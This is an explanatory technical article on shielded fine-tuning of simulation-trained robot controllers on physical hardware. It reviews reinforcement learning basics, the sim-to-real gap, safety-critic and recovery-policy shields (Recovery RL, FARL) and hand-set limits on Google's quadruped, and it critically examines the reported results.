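# Shielded fine-tuning of simulation-trained robot policies on physical hardware

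## Continuing a robot's training on hardware under a shield

Shielded fine-tuning is a way to improve a robot's controller on the physical robot while limiting damage from trial and error. The controller is a policy, a function (usually a neural network) that maps what the robot senses to the action it takes. Engineers first train the policy in a physics simulator, where a fall does no damage. They then continue training it on the real robot, where it usually performs worse than in simulation. During this second stage, a separate mechanism called the shield monitors the robot and replaces the policy's action whenever a fall, a collision or other breakage seems imminent. Research groups have tried this on robot arms, four-legged robots and race cars. Some of their shields use a simple limit on body tilt, and others use a neural network that predicts failures.

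### Reinforcement learning in outline

The training method is reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. At each time step $t$ the robot is in some state $s_t$ (for a legged robot: joint angles, body tilt, speed). The policy outputs an action $a_t$, such as a target position for each joint, and the robot moves to a new state. A reward $r_t$, a number that the engineers define, scores the step. The goal is a policy $\pi$ with the highest expected discounted return,

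$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes near rewards count for more than distant ones. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away carries about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

The reward for an action may arrive many steps later, so most algorithms for robots train a second network, called the critic, alongside the policy, called the actor. The critic estimates the future return from a state, or from an action in that state. Each update makes the actor more likely to choose actions that the critic scores highly.

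The data an algorithm can learn from affects how many hours of training it needs on a real robot. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, now the usual on-policy method, meaning that it learns only from the current policy's own behaviour. PPO runs the policy for a while, compares how well each action turned out with what the critic had predicted, and shifts probability towards the actions that did better. It then discards the data and collects more. Too large a shift can wreck the policy, so PPO limits the ratio between an action's new and old probability. Once the ratio leaves a band such as 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further in the favoured direction no longer improves the training objective. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated control tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average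 score was 0.82 with the limit and −0.39, worse than random, without it.

Off-policy methods reuse data collected by earlier policies. The one used repeatedly on hardware is soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) ran on a real quadruped and a robotic hand in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. SAC stores every step in a replay buffer as a record of the state $s$, action $a$, reward $r$ and next state $s'$. The critic $Q(s,a)$ trains on random draws from that buffer, and each draw moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the current policy would take in $s'$. An old record stays useful because it describes how the robot moved, whichever policy chose the action. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports that off-policy methods often need about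 a tenth of the data that on-policy methods need.

The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes PPO as often the practical default where a simulator can produce fresh data in bulk, while the survey *Physical AI* (2026) favours off-policy learning where interaction data is hard to collect. In *SLowRL*, however, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a jumping quadruped on hardware with PPO, and they list the amount of data it needs among their method's main limitations.

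### What the simulator gets wrong

Simulation is cheap and safe, and it can run many copies of a robot in parallel. For example, As and colleagues pretrained a walking policy on up to 8,192 simulated copies of one quadruped at once. The real robot gathers experience only in real time and needs someone to pick it up when it falls.

The drawback of training in simulation is the sim-to-real gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two things that this term often conflates. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world and the real one, and the performance gap is the difference in the same policy's return between the two, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$. A policy that tolerates errors in the simulated physics can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap. Engineers encourage this tolerance by randomly varying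 friction, mass and delays during simulated training. Daneshmand and colleagues object that the resulting policies are too cautious to use the robot's full capabilities.

Aljalbout and colleagues trace the reality gap to many small causes:

- **Dynamics.** Simulators treat links as rigid and contacts as points, while real parts bend and real feet stick and slip. A sagging battery lowers the torque that the motors can deliver, and few simulators model batteries at all.
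- **Sensing.** Real sensor noise depends on motion, temperature and surfaces. Simulated noise is often a fixed bell curve.
- **Actuation.** Real motors lag behind their commands, and manufacturers' firmware filters those commands in ways that users cannot inspect.
- **System design.** Messages arrive late or not at all. Safety mechanisms such as virtual walls are common on real robots and rare in simulation.

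If engineers add the shield only on the hardware, the policy has not trained with it in simulation, so the shield acts like another piece of physics missing from the simulator.

### Why more training can hurt a robot

Training on the real machine corrects these errors directly, but it is dangerous in two ways. The more obvious one is exploration. An algorithm finds better actions by trying some that the current policy would not rank highest, so the robot's movements include deliberate noise. SAC's objective even adds a bonus for randomness, so the actor aims, in Haarnoja and colleagues' words, "to succeed at the task while acting as randomly as possible". If the robot stumbles as a result in a simulator, it only needs to be reset.

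Fine-tuning on hardware is also dangerous, Daneshmand and colleagues write, because the updates can make a working policy worse, either temporarily or permanently. As and colleagues explain how this happens with off-policy learning. The critic learned to score actions under the simulator's physics, and some of its scores are too high for the real robot. Updates shift the policy towards these overrated actions, which take the robot into states that the critic's training covered even less well. Its scores are less accurate there, so the next update makes the policy worse still. As and colleagues reproduced this "downward spiral" on a simulated race car after only a mild change to its dynamics.

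Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Distillation*, saw something similar on real robots. Across four manipulation and walking tasks, the existing fine-tuning methods they tested made little progress or got worse. They were arguing for a rival approach, which plans with a learned model of the robot's dynamics. That may be a reason to discount the comparison a little, although As and colleagues favour standard reinforcement learning and report the same kind of failure. The drop in performance also occurs outside robotics. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) reviews several proposed causes from the wider literature, including forgetting and the sudden change in the data.

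Careful training settings prevent much of the collapse, according to As and colleagues, but they leave the exploration noise in place, so the robot still needs a safeguard.

### The parts of a shield

A shield has three parts. The trigger is a test, run at every time step, that determines whether the learner (the policy under training) may act. The backup policy takes over when the learner fails the test. Researchers call it a recovery policy if it is meant to return the robot to a safe state. The hand-back rule determines when the learner regains control.

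*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the robot's possible states into a safe set and a trigger set $\mathcal{C}_{\text{tri}}$. The trigger set contains the failure set, which for the paper's quadruped is every state with the body less than 10 centimetres off the ground, and a surrounding margin of states in which the robot is close to falling but the backup policy can still save it. If the margin is too narrow, the backup takes over too late to stop the fall, but if it is too wide, the learner rarely gets to act and so learns little.

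The learner's output is the proposed action, $a_t^{\text{prop}}$. The executed action, which the robot actually carries out, is

$$a_t^{\text{exec}}=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{backup}}(s_t) & \text{if } s_t\in\mathcal{C}_{\text{tri}},\\[2pt] \pi_{\text{backup}}(s_t) & \text{if the backup acted at } t-1 \text{ and the hand-back test fails},\\[2pt] a_t^{\text{prop}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A time step counts as an intervention if either of the first two lines applies. Without the middle line, the learner would regain control as soon as the robot left the belt, and might well steer it straight back in. Yang and colleagues point out that control can then switch rapidly back and forth between the two policies, which hampers learning. Their hand-back test uses a simplified physics model to predict where the learner's actions would take the robot over the next few steps. The learner gets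 control only if none of the predicted states is in the trigger set.

A trigger can also test the proposed action and not just the state. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, took this route with a robot arm learning to plug in a USB connector. Their trigger relies on a safety critic, a network that predicts failure where the ordinary critic predicts reward. With $c_t=1$ at a violation and 0 otherwise, its target is

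$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right].$$

The factor $(1-c_t)$ stops the sum at the first violation, so the result is a discounted probability of failure. The discount matters when choosing a threshold. At $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.9$ (an illustrative value), a collision that is certain to happen ten steps from now scores only 0.35. Shithil and Liu's recovery policy takes over when this risk is too high or when the network has seen too little similar data to estimate it reliably. The learner regains control once its proposed actions pass both tests.

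Some shields adjust a proposed action where others would switch controllers. The shield in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) searches for an action that its safety critic accepts and that is as close as possible to the proposed one. It switches to a backup policy only if the search fails.

### Where the word comes from

The term "shield" comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that systems behave as specified. Roderick Bloem and others proposed attaching a shield to a system to enforce safety properties while it runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) later applied the idea to learning agents. People usually cite the 2018 AAAI conference version.

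Their shield is a finite automaton that an algorithm constructs before learning starts. The designer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen, and supplies a coarse finite model of what the environment might do. The algorithm uses both to set up a game against the worst environment the model allows, and computes the states from which the system can stay safe forever. The shield then blocks every action that might take the system outside those states.

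Alshiekh and colleagues' running example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from being opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres and fill the tank. This limit follows from planning ahead and is not written into the specification. A robot must plan ahead in the same way to brake before it reaches an obstacle.

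The guarantee holds whatever the learning algorithm does, as long as the finite model covers everything that the real environment can do. Such a model is hard to build for a foot slipping on a floor or an arm guided by a camera, and Alshiekh and colleagues themselves note that precise models of the physical world are hard to obtain. Most hardware work therefore uses the same arrangement without the automaton. Yang and colleagues switch to a recovery controller at hand-tuned limits on height, tilt and speed. Daneshmand and colleagues do so at limits such as those on pitch and roll, and Shithil and Liu use their learned risk estimate. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses "shield" only for the automaton kind and "safety filter" for mechanisms that work directly on continuous states. Other authors use the terms more loosely, and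 "shield" here covers both.

Without the automaton, there is no proof of safety. Shithil and Liu report 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than earlier recovery-based methods, but they say they cannot guarantee zero because both their risk estimate and their recovery policy come from limited data.

### Never, or seldom enough

"Safe" has two meanings in this literature. Oh and colleagues use the strict one, in which the robot must stay out of the failure set $\mathcal{F}$ at every step with probability 1:

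$$\Pr\left[s_t\notin\mathcal{F}\ \text{for all } t\right]=1.$$

The looser meaning sets a budget. Each failure state has a cost $C$, and the expected total must stay under a limit $h$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}C(s_t)\right]\le h.$$

A budget allows failures if they are rare enough on average, and Oh and colleagues object that a rare failure may be catastrophic. Discounting loosens the budget further by giving later failures less weight. At $\gamma=0.99$, a fall that ends the run at step 500 adds less than 0.01 to the discounted sum, so a robot that reliably falls late in its runs can satisfy a budget that looks tight.

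The hardware studies do not all fit the same definition of safety. Yang and colleagues state their problem as a budget, but they want the robot to stay within it throughout training, not only at the end, and their shield checks every step. Shithil and Liu set a tolerance on the predicted risk of each action, so they also check every step but accept a nonzero risk. An hour of training without a fall is encouraging under either the budget or the strict definition, but it cannot establish that the robot meets the strict one. That requires showing that the trigger fires in time and that the backup policy always succeeds.

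### Two questions about overruled robots

When the shield intervenes, the robot takes an action that the learner did not propose, and the result still has to enter the learner's data. Yang and colleagues record the proposed action with a penalty, while Shithil and Liu record the transition that the robot actually executed. The learner might come to keep well clear of the trigger set, or it might come to rely on the shield to catch it. Alshiekh and colleagues identified the second possibility early. If an unsafe proposal earns the reward of its safe replacement, the learner never has to stop proposing it, so the shield must stay in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* is more optimistic and argues that a policy that trains and runs under the same filter learns to avoid unnecessary overrides, though whether it could then run without the filter is a separate question.

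Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their recovery policy sometimes fails to prevent a fall, which they attribute to flaws in both the policy and the trigger set. Daneshmand and colleagues had to define their safe region by hand because the boundaries learned in simulation did not match the real robot, so a shield can have its own sim-to-real gap. When a robot breaks something with the shield on, the shield may have acted too late, or the backup policy may have been unable to save the robot.

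## Robot arms: recovery policies learned from examples of failure

A shield for a four-legged robot can monitor tilt, because a robot that tilts too far is about to fall. Robot arms rarely have such a simple warning sign. Whether a gripper is about to knock over a glass depends on where the glass stands, how the gripper touches it and which way it pushes, and the robot may have only camera images to judge this from. Two research groups therefore built shields that learn from recorded failures when to intervene and what to do next.

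Recovery RL and Failure-Aware RL (FARL) both show how a learned shield works on hardware, though neither fine-tuned a policy trained in a simulator. In Recovery RL, the shield learned from offline data (recordings made beforehand), and the learner on the real arm started untrained. In FARL, the learner started from human demonstrations. Much of what they show about shields also applies to simulation-trained policies.

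### Training a safety critic

Recovery RL's safety critic comes from *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020). *Learning to be Safe* starts from the premise that a failure is easy to recognise but hard to define in advance. For example, anyone can label the moment a robot drops an object, but few people could list all the states that lead to a drop.

A classifier trained on such labels would detect a drop only as it happened. To predict one, the safety critic trains on the same recursive target that Shithil and Liu later used for their USB-plugging arm. Training reduces the squared error between $Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)$ and that target, with a delayed copy of the network supplying the next-step estimate to keep the target steady. The target is 1 at a failure, $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ one step before a certain failure, $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^2$ two steps before, and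 so on. Over many updates, high risk estimates spread backwards from the labelled failures to the actions that led to them.

The training data needs careful selection because the estimate depends on which policy acts after the first step. If the data includes runs from early in training, when the learner moved almost at random, a careful action may look dangerous only because a reckless one followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this pessimism by training the critic on runs in which it already filters the actions. They pretrain it where failures are tolerable, and suggest options including a simulator, a slow-moving robot and records of past accidents. Their shield restricts the learner to actions that the critic scores as safe enough, and has no backup policy.

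### Recovery RL on a surgical robot

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, kept this critic and added a recovery policy. The rule for choosing the executed action is

$$a_t^{\text{exec}}=\begin{cases}a_t^{\text{prop}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t^{\text{prop}})\le\varepsilon_{\text{risk}},\\[2pt] a_t^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

There is no separate hand-back test. The learner regains control as soon as it proposes an action that scores below the threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$.

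The critic and the recovery policy train first, on offline data that contains violations. The simpler form of recovery policy learns to pick the actions with the lowest critic score. A second form learns a model of the robot's dynamics and uses it to plan a low-risk sequence of actions. The learner then starts acting, and all the networks keep training on the new data. The critic trains on the action the robot executed, while the learner trains on the action it proposed. Without this relabelling, the learner rarely completed its task in simulation.

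The hardware was the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with expensive, delicate arms that are imprecise because cables drive them. The learner received overhead colour images of only 48 by 64 pixels. It started from one of two positions and had to bring the tip of the arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching red 3D-printed obstacles. A separately trained network detected collisions.

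Pretraining the shield required examples of collisions, so the group placed the robot's tip at random points and drove it towards the nearest obstacle. This gave 6,000 recorded steps, 649 of which contained violations.

Thananjeyan and colleagues used $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.55$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}=0.05$. With these settings and an accurate critic, the shield intervenes at most five steps before a collision. A collision certain to happen in five steps scores $0.55^5\approx0.0503$, just above the threshold. At six steps it scores 0.028, and the learner keeps control. For a possible collision on the next step, the shield intervenes once the probability passes about 9%. A larger $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ would give earlier warning, but in their simulated navigation tasks, too large a value spread the predicted risk over so much of the space that safe and unsafe states became hard to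 tell apart.

They compared Recovery RL with two other methods on the robot, running each algorithm three times. One was a learner with no safety mechanism. The other had no recovery policy but used the same safety critic as a penalty in the learner's objective. The score was successes divided by violations, with 1 added to each to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the better of the other two. The learner with no safety mechanism never made progress from the harder starting position. The ratio alone doesn't distinguish more successes from fewer collisions, but the separate counts show that Recovery RL generally achieved both. With only three runs per algorithm, the factor of three is a rough figure.

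The group also checked whether the recovery policy was in control when violations occurred. On the surgical robot it never was, so the critic had failed to predict them. In a simulated task of pulling one block from among others, the recovery policy was already acting in more than 95% of violations. Either the critic had predicted these violations too late or the recovery policy could not prevent them, and the count does not show which. The surgical robot needed better failure prediction, and a better recovery policy alone would not have helped.

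In further tests on the block task, Recovery RL did much worse without pretraining on failures. Stopping updates to the critic and recovery policy after pretraining hurt performance far less. Recovery RL also performed well with 1,000 pretraining steps instead of the usual 20,000. At least on this task, pretraining on a modest set of recorded failures therefore helped more than continuing to update the shield during learning.

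### FARL: demonstrating failures as well as successes

The second system goes further and freezes its shield before fine-tuning starts. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) worked with a Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm, and a learner that could already attempt its task. They wanted to prevent failures that a person has to fix, such as a broken object or a ball that has rolled out of reach.

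An operator controls the arm remotely to record three kinds of demonstration. Task demonstrations show the arm doing the job, and the learner trains on these. In recovery demonstrations, the operator waits until the arm approaches a failure and then corrects it, and the recovery policy learns from these examples. In failure demonstrations, the operator steers the arm into failures that it would probably run into by itself. Each kind takes 10 to 20 minutes to record, so a task needs 30 to 60 minutes of human work.

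The failure and task demonstrations train a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's actions will lead to. It compresses the current state into a short list of numbers $z_t$ and predicts how an action changes them. Li and colleagues added an output $C_\theta$ that estimates whether a step violates a constraint. Before the learner acts, the model plays out its proposed action and its likely next actions over a short horizon $H$ and adds up the predicted violations:

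$$C_H=\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i-t}\,C_\theta(z_i,a_i).$$

If $C_H$ exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

FARL's world model predicts what would happen if the learner stayed in control for the whole horizon, whereas Recovery RL's critic predicts the risk assuming that the shield will keep intervening later. A FARL-style shield may therefore intervene when it could still safely wait, while Recovery RL's can let the learner get closer to danger if its critic predicts that a later intervention would work. The two methods also differ in horizon, which Li and colleagues stress: FARL predicts over a short horizon and Recovery RL over the whole episode. In practice this difference is smaller than it sounds, because the surgical robot's settings limited its shield to five steps.

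The learner then trains with PPO on the real arm. The world model and recovery policy stay frozen, because real failures are too scarce to update them reliably. When the shield intervenes, the learner's training data includes the recovery action, whereas Recovery RL stores the action the learner proposed.

### Three tasks on a real arm

Li and colleagues fine-tuned for 50 episodes on each of three tasks, with the robot sensing and acting about five times a second:

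- In Fragile Push Wall, the arm pushes an object to a target behind a wall. The object counts as broken if it touches the wall.
- In Disturbed Push, the arm pushes an object to a target while a person moves a decorative flower around at random. The arm must avoid the flower.
- In Bounded Soccer, the gripper kicks a ball towards a target across uneven artificial turf. The attempt fails if the ball rolls out of bounds.

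FARL reduced failures by 73.1% on average compared with Uni-O4, an existing method that also pretrains on demonstrations and continues training with PPO but has no shield.

Part of the 73.1% reduction might come from shorter failures rather than fewer failures. The paper's chart counts "failure state-action pairs", meaning time steps in a failed state, so a ball that stayed out of bounds for several steps could be counted several times. The project page by Li and colleagues describes the same totals as failures. In simulation, where the group counted episodes containing a failure, the average reduction was 43.6%. The two numbers come from different tasks and training lengths, so the way of counting may explain only part of the difference.

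### What the 11.3% gain measures

The paper also reports that FARL raised performance by 11.3% on average. The paper's returns for the real arm are below, with the gains calculated for each method.

| Task | No shield: before → after | Gain | FARL: before → after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile Push Wall | 343.28 → 369.15 | 7.5% | 349.95 → 363.65 | 3.9% |
| Disturbed Push | 262.62 → 308.29 | 17.4% | 321.49 → 384.52 | 19.6% |
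| Bounded Soccer | 512.79 → 615.97 | 20.1% | 578.77 → 638.96 | 10.4% |
| Mean gain | | 15.0% | | 11.3% |

The 11.3% is FARL's improvement over its own starting return. The unshielded learner improved by 15.0% over its own. It also gained more in absolute terms, about 58 points on average compared with FARL's 46, so its larger percentage is not just the result of a lower starting return.

According to the project page by Li and colleagues, both methods began from the same pretrained policy, yet FARL's starting return is higher on all three tasks. The shield may already have been on when the group measured FARL's starting return, in which case the difference is the shield's effect before any learning. The difference could also be due to chance, because the starting returns have standard deviations of 121 to 150 and the methods differ by at most 66.

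If the shield was on, FARL had most of its advantage from the start. Its average lead over the unshielded learner was 44 points before fine-tuning and 31 after. The lead widened on Disturbed Push, shrank on Bounded Soccer and became a slight deficit on Fragile Push Wall. So the experiment gives no evidence that a shield helps a robot learn faster. It suggests that fine-tuning can still improve performance with a shield that prevents many failures, which is the more useful result for a robot that can break things.

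### A theorem that assumes most of its conclusion

Li and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that replacing risky actions improves performance. It uses the advantage $A^{\pi}(s,a)$, which is how much more return an action brings in a given state than the policy's average action there. They assume that the learner sometimes proposes risky actions, that the recovery policy's actions are safe except with a small probability $\epsilon_{\text{rec}}$, and that safe actions have a higher average advantage than risky ones by at least $\delta$. With $p_{\text{risk}}(s)$ as the probability of a risky proposal in state $s$, the theorem states

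$$\Delta J_{\text{FARL}}\ \ge\ \Delta J_{\text{baseline}}+\mathbb{E}_s\big[p_{\text{risk}}(s)\big]\,\delta\,(1-\epsilon_{\text{rec}})-O(\epsilon_{\text{rec}}).$$

The proof is short. The shield replaces risky actions with recovery actions, so the average advantage in a state changes by $p_{\text{risk}}(s)$ times the difference in advantage between the two kinds of action. The third assumption is that this difference is at least $\delta$. In effect, the theorem assumes that each replacement helps and multiplies that benefit by how often replacements happen.

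Even so, the original proof has a gap. Its third assumption concerns safe actions in general, while the shield executes the particular safe actions that the recovery policy chooses. A recovery policy could satisfy the assumptions and still choose safe actions, such as stopping the arm, that bring less return than the risky ones they replace. In a later workshop version, Li and colleagues assumed instead that the recovery policy's own safe actions beat the learner's risky ones by $\delta$. This closes the gap, but the assumption is now almost the same as the conclusion.

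The paper defines $\Delta J_{\text{baseline}}$ as the policy's average advantage over its own actions. This is always zero, because advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average. Under this definition the unshielded learner does not improve, but on the real arm it improved by 15%. The theorem therefore compares a fixed policy with and without a shield, and leaves out PPO's updates. It also averages over the states that the unshielded policy visits, although a shielded robot will visit different ones.

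It is reasonable to expect a shield to raise the return as soon as it is switched on if failures lower the return more than the detours that avoid them. FARL's higher starting returns are consistent with this, if the shield was on at the time. FARL gained least on Fragile Push Wall, where this condition may be harder to meet because the object has to pass close to a wall to reach its target.

### Comparing the two critics in simulation

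To compare designs over longer training, Li and colleagues built FailureBench, a set of four simulated arm tasks in which a person would have to fix any mistake. Three resemble the real tasks, and in the fourth, Bounded Push, the arm must keep a puck inside a boundary. Each learner trained for a million steps in simulation, whereas training on the real arm lasted 50 episodes.

One test replaced FARL's world model with Recovery RL's safety critic and left the rest of the system unchanged. In Bounded Soccer, failure episodes rose from 879 to 1,687, an increase of 92%. The increases were about 32% in Bounded Push and 25% in Fragile Push Wall. In Obstructed Push the difference was 14%, well within the variation between runs. The world model's advantage was greatest in Bounded Soccer, where the ball keeps rolling after the arm lets go of it. Even with the world model, there were 3,393 failure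 episodes in Fragile Push Wall.

In another test they replaced the recovery policy with a planner that used the world model to choose safe actions. This also caused more failures in every task, with 2,023 failure episodes in Bounded Soccer. Thananjeyan and colleagues had found the reverse on their simulated block tasks, where planning did better than a learned recovery policy. But their learned policy was trained only to lower the critic's score, so it inherited the critic's errors, whereas FARL's was trained on demonstrated rescues. Planning may work better than a policy trained on a flawed critic but worse than one trained on good demonstrations of recovery.

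FailureBench also included three standard algorithms that build safety into the learning objective and use no recovery policy. Starting from the same pretrained policy, they reached average returns between 95 and 421 on Bounded Push, compared with 4,594 for FARL. Li and colleagues suspect that these objectives pull the policy away from what it learned in pretraining. If so, the same could happen to a policy pretrained in a simulator.

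### What carries over to policies trained in simulation

The switching mechanism should work unchanged for policies trained in simulation, because a shield of either kind checks a proposed action in the same way wherever the policy was trained. Li and colleagues collected failures for FailureBench by adding noise to the pretrained policy's actions and keeping the runs that failed, so the examples resembled the failures that fine-tuning was likely to cause. Doing this on hardware would mean breaking things, but a team that already has a simulator could do it easily.

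The risk estimates are less reliable. The benchmark *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three manipulation policies in simulation and on a real Franka arm, with 30 runs in each of 12 matched conditions. Success rates in the two settings were strongly correlated (0.91), but rates of safety violations were almost uncorrelated (0.09). The same kinds of failure did occur in both settings. For example, one policy opened a drawer only after knocking an object over. A safety critic trained in simulation may therefore learn what failures look like but give wrong estimates of how likely they are, and those estimates determine whether its threshold is crossed.

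A test on a real quadruped supports this. Yang and colleagues found that, early in training, a Recovery RL critic pretrained in simulation switched to the recovery policy in 75.6% of steps, compared with 6.8% for their own trigger, although neither robot fell. They had pretrained the critic on a policy that sought out violations, so the pessimism that Srinivasan and colleagues warned about probably contributed alongside the sim-to-real gap.

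One remedy is to correct the risk estimate with some real data. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) note in *MESA* that earlier safety critics needed offline data from the same environment where the robot would later work. A weak battery or a worn joint changes which actions are dangerous, even if the forbidden states stay the same. They therefore pretrained a critic across many versions of an environment with different dynamics, so that a few updates would adapt it to a new one. They adapted it with a dataset 10 to 100 times smaller than the pretraining data, and violations fell by up to half. They tested this only in simulation. The natural extension is to pretrain on many randomised simulators and treat the real robot as the new environment, but real physics may differ in ways that the randomisation does not cover.

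In *SafeLoop*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a related division of labour on real arms. Their risk predictor can learn from real video clips labelled by people. A second network, which decides when to move the arm back to an earlier safe position, trains in simulation and runs on the real robot without further reinforcement learning. They report roughly 70% fewer hazards across simulated and real tasks. However, the policy under the shield never changes, so the predictor does not have to keep up with shifting behaviour, as it would during fine-tuning.

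Some arm tasks need no examples of failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) describes a safety layer for a KUKA arm that plays air hockey and fine-tunes its policy on the real table. The layer uses equations for the arm's motion and the forbidden region to convert each proposed action into one that keeps the arm within its limits. It can still fail when no safe action exists. In a simulated test with ten obstacles moving faster than the robot, 13% of runs failed even though the controller knew the obstacles' exact speeds. The method also needs a usable model of how the robot's actions affect the constraint, which is realistic for keeping an arm off a table but much less so for keeping a ball in bounds on uneven turf.

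## Google's quadruped: a controller that takes over before a fall

A quadruped's warning signs are simple enough for hand-set limits, whereas robot arms needed shields that learned from recorded failures. In 2022, Yang and colleagues at Google used such limits on a real quadruped as it learned to walk with less energy, walk with its feet close together and balance on two legs. The robot never fell while learning the two walking tasks but fell four times while learning to balance. Only the balancing task started from a policy trained in simulation, so only that task tests shielded fine-tuning.

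### A precursor tested only in simulation

Wenhao Yu, one of the group, had already worked on a similar design. In *Protective Policy Transfer*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2020) trained a task policy and a protective policy to keep the robot from falling. A third network estimated how safe the robot would be if the task policy took one more action and the protective policy then took over. The extra action matters because the protective policy may be able to prevent a fall now but not one step later.

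With a single threshold on this estimate, the robot kept switching between the two policies and drifted into states that neither had trained on. Yu and colleagues therefore used two thresholds. The protective policy took over when the estimate dropped below the lower threshold and kept control until the estimate rose above the higher one.

In a new environment, the robot started with the protective policy in full control. The algorithm lowered the first threshold from trial to trial until the robot failed once, then lowered the second until it failed again. Adaptation therefore caused at most two failures. The algorithm changed only the thresholds, not the policy's weights, so this was not fine-tuning.

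All the tests took place in simulation, including one with a model of the Unitree A1, the quadruped that the Google group later used on hardware. In that test, the new environment had weaker motors and a flight of low steps. The method scored 1,282, against 475 for a policy trained only with randomised physics. A more thorough search for good thresholds reached 1,616 but caused about ten failures.

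The design relies on the protective policy handling unfamiliar physics better than the task policy does. Any shield whose backup policy comes from a simulator relies on a similar assumption. Yu and colleagues tested the assumption on three simpler robots by moving both policies to a different simulator. The protective policies kept the robots safe for 75% to 100% of the maximum run length, compared with 15% to 30% for the task policies. Standing upright probably depends less on the exact physics than running does.

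### A gait policy above a model predictive controller

In the 2022 system, the learner does not command the motors. It is a small neural network that sets the robot's gait through a few numbers:

- **Stepping frequency:** how many cycles each leg completes per second.
- **Swing ratio:** the share of each cycle that a foot spends in the air.
- **Phase offsets:** how far each leg's cycle lags behind that of the front right leg. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together.
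- **Foot placement:** how far to the side each foot lands. The learner sets this only when practising the narrow walk, which the paper calls the catwalk.

A model predictive controller (MPC) turns these numbers into motor torques 250 times a second. *Fast and Efficient Locomotion via Learned Gait Transitions* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes how such a controller works. It treats the robot as one rigid body with massless legs. At each update, it calculates the forces that the feet on the ground should exert over the next moments to keep the body on course, within the limits of friction and motor strength. It applies the first set of forces, then recalculates from the robot's new state. The feet in the air follow a planned arc to their next foothold.

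This arrangement makes shielding easier. When the learner explores, it tries an unusual rhythm or foot position while the controller underneath keeps balancing the robot. A network that set joint angles directly would add its exploration noise to every motor. The controller still cannot balance some gaits, such as one that leaves the robot on a single leg for too long. Yang and colleagues report that the unshielded methods they considered could not complete even ten runs on the real robot without a fall, so the controller alone was not enough. But it could make the robot walk before any learning, so the paper's description of the two walking policies as trained from scratch applies only to the network that sets the gait.

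### Choosing the limits

The simulated experiments used a model of the Unitree Laikago, a 24-kilogram quadruped. Its shield takes over if any of these conditions holds:

- The body is lower than 0.40 metres or higher than 0.55 metres.
- Roll or pitch exceeds 0.26 radians, about 15 degrees.
- The body moves sideways faster than 0.5 metres per second.
- The roll angle changes faster than 0.5 radians per second, about 29 degrees per second.

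The hardware experiments used the A1, which weighs 12.7 kilograms and stands lower. Its height limits are 0.2 and 0.3 metres, and its other limits are the same. The robot counts as fallen when its body is less than 0.1 metres off the ground, so once the body drops below the lower height limit, the backup policy has at most 10 centimetres in which to stop the fall.

These limits build on capturability theory, which studies when a legged robot can still regain its balance. *Quadruped Capturability and Push Recovery via a Switched-Systems Characterization of Dynamic Balance* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) defines a state as viable if at least one course of action from it never ends in a fall. Viability is hard to compute for a whole robot, so researchers use a simpler test based on the capture point, the point on the ground where the robot must centre its support to come to a stop.

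A common simplified model treats the robot as a pendulum standing on its pivot. With the body's centre of mass at horizontal position $c$ and constant height $h$, the centre of support at $p$ and gravity $g$, the body accelerates away from its support:

$$\ddot{c}=\frac{g}{h}\,(c-p).$$

The body comes to rest only if its support is at the capture point, $p=c+\dot{c}\sqrt{h/g}$. The faster the body moves, the further out its support must be. For an A1 moving sideways at 0.5 metres per second with its body at a height of 0.3 metres, the capture point is about 9 centimetres to the side. Yang and colleagues chose their first limits to keep the capture point within 10 centimetres for the A1 and 15 for the Laikago, so the sideways speed limit fits the theory well.

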